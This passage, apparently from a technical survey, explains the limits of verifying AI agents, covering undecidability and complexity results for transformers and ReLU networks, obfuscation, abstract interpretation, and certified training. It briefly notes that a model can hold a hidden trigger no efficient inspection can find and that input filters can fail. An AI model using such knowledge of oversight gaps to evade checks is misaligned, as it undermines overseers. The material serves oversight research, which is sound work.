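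The fixed-precision theorem therefore gives an overseer little reassurance. It shows only that no single transformer works at every length, and no real run comes near $10^{38}$ tokens. Within any realistic limit, some transformer can follow a given program step by step, writing tokens in proportion to the number of steps. The time-bounded version of the halting argument then applies too. For a predictor that is right about all such transformers, the number of steps it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens they may write.

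The fixed-precision limit disappears when a transformer has a loop and a memory. Qiao and colleagues define an agent whose memory initially holds the input. A transformer reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If the agent continues, a second transformer computes the next step, a simple tool writes the result into the memory, and the cycle repeats. To imitate a Turing machine, the agent keeps the machine's state and data in memory and carries out one of the machine's steps per cycle. The precision the transformers need depends on the machine but does not grow with the length of the input. One transformer with two prompts can do both jobs, and the same few tools work for every program. Such agents are therefore Turing-complete, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they will ever approve more than 1,000 dollars.

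An overseer can estimate how often an agent misbehaves on the invoices the company expects, even where a yes-or-no question about its behavior is undecidable. *SoK* (2025), a paper on permissions for language-model agents, equates predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action with the halting problem, and infers that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. That doesn't follow, because the theorem applies to the whole class of agents, not to the particular one an auditor has.

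Real agents also run programs less faithfully than the agent in the proof. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations, once in a single request and once through a loop that handled one operation at a time. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. But the agent built on GLM4.5-air still got 216 expressions wrong. It chose the wrong operation 60 times, miscalculated 66 times, and broke the required format or ran out of space 90 times. None of the three was a frontier model, and an agent that can run code avoids most of these errors. The errors don't make an agent easier to predict, because the overseer has to predict them too.

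### Why being finite helps so little

Every agent that anyone deploys is finite, so in principle an overseer can settle questions about it by checking every case. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the auditor wants to cover all prompts of 1,000 tokens. There are

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

of them. A computer that had tried $10^{18}$ prompts per second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{35}$ by now. That covers every prompt of seven tokens but not every prompt of eight. A computer a million times faster would manage one token more.

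Enumeration works when the set of inputs is small. Suppose the invoice form has no memo field, only one of 200 suppliers and an amount in whole cents up to 100,000 dollars. There are then two billion possible invoices, and a small network could process them all within a day. A developer who wants a checkable agent might therefore leave out free-text fields. Even then, enumeration is slow if the agent uses a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that explores the situations a model can reach in a small decision problem, where the model's choice depends only on the current situation. The approach is feasible, but each situation requires a new prompt, a generated answer and a step that extracts the chosen action, which limits how large the problem can be.

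The interesting question is whether a cleverer method could always avoid the enumeration. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the question, which here includes the network and the specification. Four classes matter for the results below:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
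- NEXPTIME is the same with exponentially long certificates and exponential checking time.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.) NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm if P ≠ NP, which is unproven, but problems that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have none.

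### A logical formula inside a network

For ReLU networks, the basic question is whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that this question is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into networks. The satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem, asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", all of which must hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate this clause as

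$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\bigr)$$

If at least one of the three parts holds, the sum $a + b + (1-c)$ is at least 1, the maximum is 0, and $y = 1$. If none holds, the sum is 0 and so is $y$. The ReLU keeps $y$ at exactly 1 even when two or three parts hold. The network then adds the values of $y$ for all $n$ clauses, and the total $s$ equals $n$ only if every clause holds.

Suppose the invoice form has one tick box for each variable in a logical formula, and the network approves $1400 \cdot \max(0, s - (n-1))$ dollars, where $s$ is the number of the formula's $n$ clauses that the ticks satisfy. The network then pays 1,400 dollars if the ticks satisfy the whole formula and nothing otherwise. A tool that could quickly determine, for every such network, whether a payment can exceed 1,000 dollars could also quickly solve the satisfiability problem.

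Verifiers usually allow any number between 0 and 1 as an input, so the proof needs an extra part that excludes values in between. For each input $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, Katz and colleagues compute

$$\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

and require a result between 0 and $\varepsilon$. This doesn't work, because $x = 0.5$ gives 0 and passes. Requiring exactly $\varepsilon$ does work, since only 0 and 1 give that value. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the published proof was flawed here, found a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, and repaired both, so the theorem stands.

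They also found that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output and only three different weight values, so a network doesn't have to be deep to be hard to analyse. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

A single invoice can prove a violation, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof of safety that works for every safe network. Großmann cites a 2025 result by Yao that checking whether a policy meets a strict safety requirement is, in some settings, complete for coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof.

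### What changes when the input is text

The main results for transformers concern models that read a text once and accept or reject it, such as a model that screens invoices and releases the payment when it accepts. They address whether there is any text the model accepts. Such a model cannot run arbitrary programs by itself, but a question about texts of every length can still be undecidable.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text, if its attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and its position encodings are expressive enough. This holds even if the number of bits in its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Capping the length makes the question decidable for every kind of transformer. It is then NP-complete if a cap of 1,000 tokens counts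 as 1,000 symbols in the size of the question, and NEXPTIME-complete if the cap is written as an ordinary number, where each extra digit allows texts ten times as long. Fixing the number of bits also makes the question decidable, without any cap, but it can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that undecidability also arises with softmax attention, even in transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can average over the whole text to get the share of tokens that are, say, the letter $a$. If it then sets this share to zero at every position that doesn't hold a $b$ and averages again, it gets the share of $a$'s times the share of $b$'s. By repeating this step, it can evaluate any polynomial in the letter counts.

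One such transformer could accept exactly those memos in which the numbers of $a$'s, $b$'s and $c$'s, written $x$, $y$ and $z$, are all at least one and satisfy $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$. Euler's work on cubes implies that it accepts nothing, though this isn't obvious from its weights. No algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers (the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem), so no algorithm can tell for every transformer of this kind whether it accepts any text. The construction needs precision that grows with the text, so it fails on hardware with a fixed number of bits.

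Some cases remain very hard even with fixed precision. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard attention, where each position selects the single highest-scoring position and ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete.

In their proof, a small transformer checks a very long record, written as blocks that each contain an $N$-bit counter and a symbol. At each block, the transformer uses attention to find the previous block and checks that the counter has gone up by one. When the counter returns to zero, a new row begins. Attention can also find the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the cell directly above in the previous row. A transformer whose size is polynomial in $N$ can therefore check a table with $2^N$ columns and any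 number of rows, which is enough for the full record of a computer with $2^N$ memory cells. One such computer counts up to about $2^{2^N}$ before it stops, and the transformer accepts only the record of that count. For $N = 10$, the record has more than $10^{308}$ steps.

The problem's higher complexity depends on the ability to find the most recent match. If attention looks only backwards and always takes the earliest match, the problem drops to NEXPTIME. It is also in NEXPTIME for fixed-width transformers with repeating position marks and no restriction on where attention looks, because they can't distinguish two occurrences of the same symbol with the same mark, and so can't find the most recent one.

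Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, so an auditor has no generally efficient way to confirm that an updated model behaves like the one already approved. They also show that a transformer can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest finite automaton, a kind of flowchart, that accepts the same texts. Translating the weights into a flowchart that a person could follow may therefore be hopeless, even when an equivalent one exists.

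| System | Assumptions | Is there an allowed input with the given output? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Real-valued inputs, linear conditions on inputs and outputs | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues, repaired by Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU network | As above, with a bounded number of ReLUs | Polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| Transformer encoder | Averaging hard attention, rich position marks, precision unbounded or logarithmic in text length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
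| Transformer encoder | As above, with a cap on text length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the cap counts | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed-width arithmetic, text of any length | Decidable; in NEXPTIME with repeating position marks, NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary ones | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer | Unique-hard attention, text of any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
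| Transformer | Softmax attention, two layers, precision that grows with the text | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |

The NP-completeness results are the most relevant to a deployed model. The undecidable and EXPSPACE-complete cases depend on texts of unlimited length, and no context window holds $10^{308}$ tokens. Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, a violating prompt is a short certificate, so the question of whether one exists is in NP, provided that the cap adds 1,000 to the input size and not just its four digits. Files partly remove this length limit for an agent that can read and write them, because it can work through a record far longer than its context window, one piece at a time.

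### Programs rewritten to be unreadable

NP-hardness implies that some networks are hard to analyse, but it doesn't provide a way to generate networks that are hard on average. Cryptography provides problems that can be generated at will and that no known efficient algorithm solves. Program obfuscation uses such problems to make a program's code hard to analyse.

An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its outputs. Ideally, an efficient reader would learn nothing from the new text that they couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, but a weaker guarantee is possible under well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If two programs have the same size and agree on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can determine which one it was. The obfuscated text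 therefore reveals no more than the least revealing program of the same size and behaviour would.

This removes much of the advantage that static analysis has over testing. An auditor with the full text of a well-obfuscated program may be no better off than someone who can only submit invoices and see the payments. Under cryptographic assumptions, a model can also contain a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection can find. Input filters have a related limit. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

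Known general-purpose obfuscators enlarge and slow programs far too much to be used on a language model. An overseer can also reject an unreadable harness, since the developer must have a readable version. The overseer can't do this with the weights, because they are unreadable from the start and the developer has no readable version to provide.

### Networks that nobody designed to be hard

The hard networks in these proofs are specially built to encode a logical formula, a polynomial equation or the record of a long computation. A network produced by ordinary training may be easy to analyse. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables.

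Some evidence suggests that trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to networks that issue collision warnings for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$ activation patterns. The verifier splits a ReLU into its two states only when it has to, and the nesting depth of these splits stayed well below 300 on every property tested. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) likewise calls the method promising in practice, though exponential in the worst case.

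Proof time still rose steeply as the range of inputs widened. Katz and colleagues took one input to a network that is tiny by current standards and checked whether small changes to it could alter the network's advice. The proof took 6 seconds when each input value could move by 0.01 and 14,560 seconds when it could move by 0.1, about 2,400 times as long for a range ten times as wide.

It is less clear whether training ever produces the structures used in the proofs. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether the number of $b$'s in a text is at most the $k$-th power of the number of $a$'s, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The models were at least 99 percent accurate on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94 percent accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. So training can produce polynomial counting, but only approximately, and the undecidability proof needs exact counting.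 Qiao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the training process and the chain of thought, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length.

 

These results are evidence only against perfect accuracy at every input length, and an overseer has little need for that. A model can run a real algorithm on every input it will ever meet and still make mistakes on others. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a systematic trial-and-error search on Sudokus. The models reliably solved very hard puzzles as long as they periodically summarised their work to keep the context short. Models of the same size that didn't summarise failed beyond a certain context length. Brösamle and Eckstein stress that training may not find a computation even if a transformer can represent it. Jiang and colleagues prove that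 training does find their constructions, but only for an idealised learning procedure.

General-purpose language models raise a further difficulty, because the prompt can contain a hard problem. Suppose an ordinary model, not designed to resist analysis, is given a long logical formula and instructed to approve a payment if the memo lists truth values that satisfy it. Checking those values is simple and mechanical. If the model does this without mistakes, some memo leads to a payment exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A tool that could determine, for every set of instructions, whether any memo leads to a payment would therefore solve satisfiability for every formula that fits in the prompt, even though the weights never change. Real payment rules don't look like this, so a typical company's question may be much easier. But the hope that trained networks are easy cases is better founded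 for a narrow network that reads a few numbers than for a model that follows arbitrary instructions.

All these bounds apply to tools that must answer every question correctly. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete, so the bounds don't directly apply to them. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for restricted kinds of transformers that cannot encode large counters and may be easier to verify. An overseer who accepts "unknown" as an answer can use a fast, sound tool on any network, but the difficulty then shows up in how often the tool gives that answer.

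## How sound over-approximation works and why it becomes too loose

A fast, sound tool avoids the worst-case hardness results by computing with approximate sets instead of exact ones. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is the theory of how to do this without missing any behaviour. The tool works through the program roughly as a computer would, but each variable holds a description of many possible values instead of just one.

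Such a description is called an abstract value. For example, the interval [3, 12] can stand for the set {3, 7, 12}. It also covers 5, which is not in the set, and this imprecision is the price of a short description. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the set of concrete values that the abstract value $a$ covers. The tool replaces each operation $f$ in the program with an abstract operation $f^\#$ for which

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a))$$

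The abstract result must therefore cover everything the real operation can produce from values in $\gamma(a)$. To add two intervals, the tool adds their lower ends and their upper ends, so $[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d]$. To subtract them, it subtracts each end of the second interval from the opposite end of the first, so $[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c]$. If every operation meets this condition, so does any sequence of them, because each step starts from a set that already contains all the true values. This argument holds for programs of any size, including networks with billions of weights.

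Intervals are one kind of abstract value. A tool could keep less information, such as only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. It could then determine that the product of two negative numbers is positive, but not the sign of the sum of a positive and a negative number. A tool could also keep more information, such as linear relations between variables (for example, that the total equals the price plus tax). This gives tighter results but takes much more computation.

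### Loops, widening and narrowing

Code with loops needs an extra step, because the tool doesn't know in advance how many rounds to follow. Consider a harness that counts something up to 100:

`x = 0; while x < 100: x = x + 1`

The tool looks for an interval $X$ that contains the value of x every time the program checks the loop condition. At the first check, x is 0. At any later check, x was at most 99 one round earlier and has since gone up by 1. So $X$ must satisfy

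$$X \supseteq [0,0] \cup \bigl((X \cap (-\infty, 99]) + 1\bigr)$$

The tool could start with [0, 0] and repeatedly add whatever the right-hand side produces. It would get [0, 1], then [0, 2], and would settle on [0, 100] after 100 rounds. With a limit of a billion, this would take a billion rounds, and with no limit it would never end.

Widening avoids this by deliberately overshooting. Because the upper end grows between [0, 0] and [0, 1], the tool sets it to infinity. The resulting interval, $[0, \infty)$, meets the condition because the right-hand side is then [0, 100], which lies inside it. The bound is sound but nearly useless, since it gives no upper limit.

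Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision. The tool evaluates the right-hand side once more, starting from $[0, \infty)$, and gets [0, 100]. This interval is still sound because one correct step from a set that contains every true value yields another such set. The program leaves the loop only when x is at least 100, so the tool has proved that x is exactly 100 on exit.

A small change to the program makes narrowing fail. Suppose the loop runs forever, and in each round the harness either does nothing or, if x is below 100, adds 1. The true range is still 0 to 100. But an idle round leaves x unchanged, so the right-hand side now includes all of $X$, and evaluating it from $[0, \infty)$ returns $[0, \infty)$ again. A common remedy is to widen first to constants that appear in the program, here 100, and only then to infinity. The interval [0, 100] meets the condition, so the tool stops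 there.

Designers tailor tools to particular programs in many such ways. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview on Cousot's website, notes that industry uses tools that raise few or no false alarms on specific families of programs and properties. An auditor can therefore hope for a precise analysis of a harness written in a predictable style.

### Two neurons that cancel

A feed-forward network has no loops, so it needs no widening. Its bounds become loose for a different reason, which two neurons are enough to show. Suppose an agent holds a payment for human review whenever a score $y$ exceeds 0.25. The score depends on one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

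$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$$

The two neurons are identical, so they cancel and $y$ is always 0.5. The agent holds every payment, and the tool has to prove that it does.

**Intervals.** The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps one range per neuron. ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in [0, 1]. Subtraction pairs the lower end of each range with the upper end of the other, which gives [−1, 1] for $h_1 - h_2$ and [−0.5, 1.5] for $y$. Because the lower end is below 0.25, the tool returns "unknown". A score of −0.5 would require $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, which is impossible because the two neurons are equal, but the intervals don't record that equality.

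**Linear relaxation.** This method bounds each neuron by straight lines in terms of its input. A ReLU whose input may be either positive or negative is undecided. On the range [−1, 1], it lies between two parallel lines:

$$0.5x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5$$

The smallest possible $y$ combines the lower line for $h_1$ with the upper line for $h_2$, and the largest combines them the other way round:

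$$y \ge 0.5x - (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5 = 0, \qquad y \le (0.5x + 0.5) - 0.5x + 0.5 = 1$$

The terms in $x$ now cancel, and the range shrinks to [0, 1]. This is half as wide as before but still too wide for a proof.

A different lower line doesn't help. Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, and it gives $y \ge (\alpha - 0.5)x$. The worst case is $-|\alpha - 0.5|$, so 0.5 is already the best slope. Some tools use the whole triangle formed by the ReLU's graph and its upper line. This triangle is the smallest convex shape containing the graph, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is a sound relaxation. But at $x = 0$ it allows $h_1 = 0$ together with $h_2 = 0.5$, which again makes $y$ zero. The remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

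**Zonotopes.** A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Let $x = e_1$. The band between the two parallel lines then becomes

$$h_1 = 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_3$$

where $e_2$ and $e_3$ stand for the unknown position of each neuron inside its band. Subtracting removes the shared $e_1$ and leaves $y = 0.5 + 0.25e_2 - 0.25e_3$, which again ranges from 0 to 1.

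The tool can use branch and bound to split the problem at $x = 0$, where the ReLU changes slope. If $x \le 0$, both neurons output exactly 0, so $y = 0.5$. If $x \ge 0$, both output exactly $x$, so $y = x - x + 0.5 = 0.5$. These two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

In general, branch and bound first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If that bound doesn't settle the problem, the method picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem into the case where the neuron is on and the case where it is off, and bounds each separately. It drops every case that a bound settles and splits the rest further. Once a case has no undecided neurons, its ReLU pattern is fixed, so linear programming can settle it exactly. Given enough time, the method is therefore complete for ReLU networks.

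| Method | What it keeps | Range of $y$ | Proves $y > 0.25$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | One range per neuron | −0.5 to 1.5 | No |
| Zonotopes | Centre plus shared unknowns | 0 to 1 | No |
| Linear relaxation | Lines above and below each neuron | 0 to 1 | No |
| Linear relaxation, split at $x = 0$ | The same, in two cases | Exactly 0.5 | Yes |

Splitting helps plain intervals much less. For $x$ in [0, 1], they still give [−0.5, 1.5] because they don't track how the neurons' values are related, even when both neurons are on. To finish the proof, the tool would have to cut this half into pieces narrower than 0.25, which takes five pieces instead of one.

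### How the looseness grows with depth

Real networks have many neurons whose effects partly cancel, and the error from one layer becomes the starting width of the next. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly intervals widen in an untrained network, whose weights are random.

Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs and its weights form the matrix $W$. When each input $j$ has an interval of width $w_j$, the interval of output $i$ has width

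$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|\, w_j$$

The absolute value is needed because an input that can move in either direction widens the output whatever the sign of its weight.

Now let the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. This is a standard choice for ReLU networks, since it keeps the typical size of the activations about constant from layer to layer. The average absolute value of such a weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{2/n} = 2/\sqrt{\pi n}$. If all inputs have width $w$, an output therefore has a width of about

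$$n \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\, w = 2\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}\; w$$

With 256 inputs, the factor is about 18.

The ReLU then halves the width on average. Because the weights are symmetric around zero, an interval $[l, u]$ is as likely as its mirror image $[-u, -l]$. After the ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add up to $u - l$, so their average is half that. A full layer of 256 neurons therefore multiplies the width by $\sqrt{256/\pi}$, or about 9. After four layers the factor is about 6,600, and after eight it is about 44 million.

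The true range of the activations hardly grows after the first layer. The ninefold growth in the first layer is real, because some combination of small changes to the 256 independent inputs can push a neuron that far. But over a small range of inputs, the network is almost linear, and the effects of one input along different paths mostly cancel. The table gives the average widths after the ReLU in each layer when each input can move by 0.01 in either direction, a starting width of 0.02.

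| Layers | Interval width | Approximate true width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 130 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 880,000 | 0.18 |

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the lost cancellation in one formula. In a network without ReLUs, an input range with radius $\epsilon$ produces outputs with these radii:

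$$\text{exact: } |W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{intervals: } |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first and takes absolute values at the end, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation. If the two-neuron example had no ReLUs, the exact radius would be $|1 - 1| = 0$ and the interval radius would be $1 + 1 = 2$. The typical magnitude of a sum of $n$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $n$.

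Mao and colleagues define "tightness" as the exact width divided by the interval width. They prove that, when the weights are random, tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. For a linear network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, tightness is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide.

Rescaling the weights leaves the intervals just as wide relative to the activations. Shi and colleagues choose initial weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which keeps the interval width constant from layer to layer. This makes training more stable, since one common default would multiply the width by 45 in a layer with 32,768 inputs. But with 256 units per layer, the smaller weights also shrink typical activations by a factor of about 9 per layer.

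### When every action is allowed

Suppose the network computes a score for each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest score. If the tool has bounded the score of action $a$ by $[l_a, u_a]$, it can rule out $a$ when some other action's lower bound exceeds $u_a$. It can rule out nothing at all when

$$\max_a l_a \;\le\; \min_a u_a$$

At this point the bound is vacuous because it doesn't rule out any action as the top scorer. Any action's score might be at its upper bound while all the others are at their lower bounds. If all the intervals are equally wide, this happens once their width reaches the distance between the highest and lowest midpoints.

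In the network above, this takes only three layers of weights. Two hidden layers widen the intervals to 1.6, and the weights that compute the scores multiply that width by 18, to about 29. The midpoints of ten such scores typically span about 5. The bound therefore rules out none of the ten actions, even though each true score has a range of only about 0.4.

Training for accuracy doesn't remove the looseness. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 in a small four-layer convolutional network trained to classify photographs and to resist small malicious changes to them. Intervals therefore overestimated the effect of a tiny change to the input about a thousandfold. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports that bounds also loosen as networks grow, even when the networks are trained with interval bounds. In a two-layer model,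 the accuracy the method could prove was 0.99 percentage points below the measured accuracy, but the gap widened quickly as the models became more complex. Bounds from affine arithmetic, the idea behind zonotopes, narrowed the gap.

### The price of tighter bounds

According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), operations on interval matrices take at most four times as much computation as ordinary matrix operations, even when the weights themselves are uncertain. An auditor can therefore bound any network they have enough compute to run, but the answer will usually be "unknown".

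Linear relaxation requires more computation than intervals, because the tool traces the lines for each neuron back through all earlier layers. For a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, this takes roughly 900 times as many multiplications. The amount of computation still grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The advantage is that the tool loses precision only at undecided neurons, since a ReLU that is always on or always off is already a straight line. When the range of inputs is small, most neurons are decided and the bounds can be very tight. As the range widens, more neurons become undecided, and their errors make more neurons undecided in later layers.

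Language models also use operations that need their own bounds, such as the multiplication of two uncertain numbers in attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) develops tighter bounds for these products. In a closed loop, the errors can also build up over time.

Splitting can remove the error completely, but the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron. With 30 undecided neurons, there can be about a billion cases, which would take 12 days to check at a millisecond each. With 40, checking could take 35 years. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 percent of neurons are undecided in the networks and input ranges that researchers usually study. In a network with 10,000 ReLUs, that would be 100 neurons and up to about $10^{30}$ cases.

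Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds settle most cases early. A tool that spends more time on each bound has fewer cases to examine, so designers have to balance the time per bound against the number of cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that leading tools have converged on pairs of linear bounds that are fast to compute, adding constraints where needed.

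An auditor can also divide the set of inputs into parts and prove each part separately. This works well when only a few inputs vary. If an invoice agent reads three numbers, cutting each range into 100 parts produces a million small problems. But with 256 varying inputs, cutting each range in two produces $2^{256}$ problems, or about $10^{77}$.

Using a smaller input set also helps little when the bounds widen by a factor of 9 per layer. In the random network with eight layers of weights, each input could vary over a range of only about 0.00000005 before the interval bounds became vacuous. The auditor could shrink the specification that much, but the proof would then cover almost none of the invoices the company expects.

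### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can instead train a network so that a verifier can prove properties of it. Most research on this concerns image classifiers and a specification called local robustness, which requires the network to keep the correct label for an image when each pixel value changes by at most $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 2/255 allows a change of up to two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves local robustness.

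Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network robust in practice. At each training step, an attack searches for a harmful change to the image, and the network learns from the altered image. The attack may miss the worst change, so the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead bounds the network's scores over all allowed changes and reduces the loss that these bounds imply. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value proves that the worst-case loss is also low.

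The leading methods combine the two. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's output while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. The table gives both networks' results, in percent, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet).

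| Images | $\epsilon$ | Teacher, standard accuracy | Student, standard accuracy | Student, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

The teachers' certified accuracy was about zero. For each teacher, the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved nothing about any of the first ten images.

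The teachers may still be more robust than the students. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ at 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed to change the teacher's correct answer on 72.41 percent of images, compared with 68.39 percent for the student. Certified training mostly changes how much the overseer can know. The verifier proved all but about 3 percentage points of the student's cases that survived the attacks, while nearly all of the teacher's remained unknown. Certified training also lowered standard accuracy by 9 percentage points at the smaller $\epsilon$ and 20 at the larger one.

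Careful tuning somewhat improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for the best settings of several existing methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one method reached 81.96 percent standard and 64.11 percent certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, another reached 39.75 and 30.67 percent, a higher certified accuracy than Melis and colleagues' student achieved at nearly the same standard accuracy.

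There has been little progress at 8/255. Plain interval training, the oldest method in the comparison, reached 35.35 percent certified accuracy after Kaulen and colleagues tuned it, only half a point below the student in the table. SortNet, a specialised design, does better, with 40.39 percent certified and 54.84 percent standard accuracy. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any input, so if the top score leads by more than $2\epsilon$, no allowed change can overturn it, and checking this requires no relaxation.

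Many of these published figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too. When they chose settings on separate images instead, their CIFAR-10 results were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

Verification is also still slow after such training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the best networks from two of the methods on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours without changing the best trade-offs between the two accuracies.

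The best training methods use intervals, the loosest bounds, even though linear relaxation is much tighter. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tighter relaxations make the training problem less smooth and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues add that interval training changes the network until intervals fit it well. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training raised the tightness of their four-layer network from 0.001 to 0.803, while standard accuracy fell from 81.2 to 63.0 percent.

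The loss of accuracy has a structural cause. In a linear network with two layers of weights, intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. When this condition holds, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix typically determine all the others, so with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, only 511 of the 65,536 signs can be chosen freely. A network that can't subtract one piece of evidence from another has trouble making fine distinctions. Shi and colleagues also found that interval training tends to switch neurons off permanently, which reduces their interval width to zero but also means they contribute nothing to the output.

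Newer methods therefore aim for only moderate tightness and rely on a stronger verifier for the rest. One applies intervals to small regions around the worst inputs an attack can find. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, its tightness was only 0.182, but it had higher standard accuracy (75.6 percent) and certified accuracy (57.7 percent) than plain interval training, which certified 51.3 percent.

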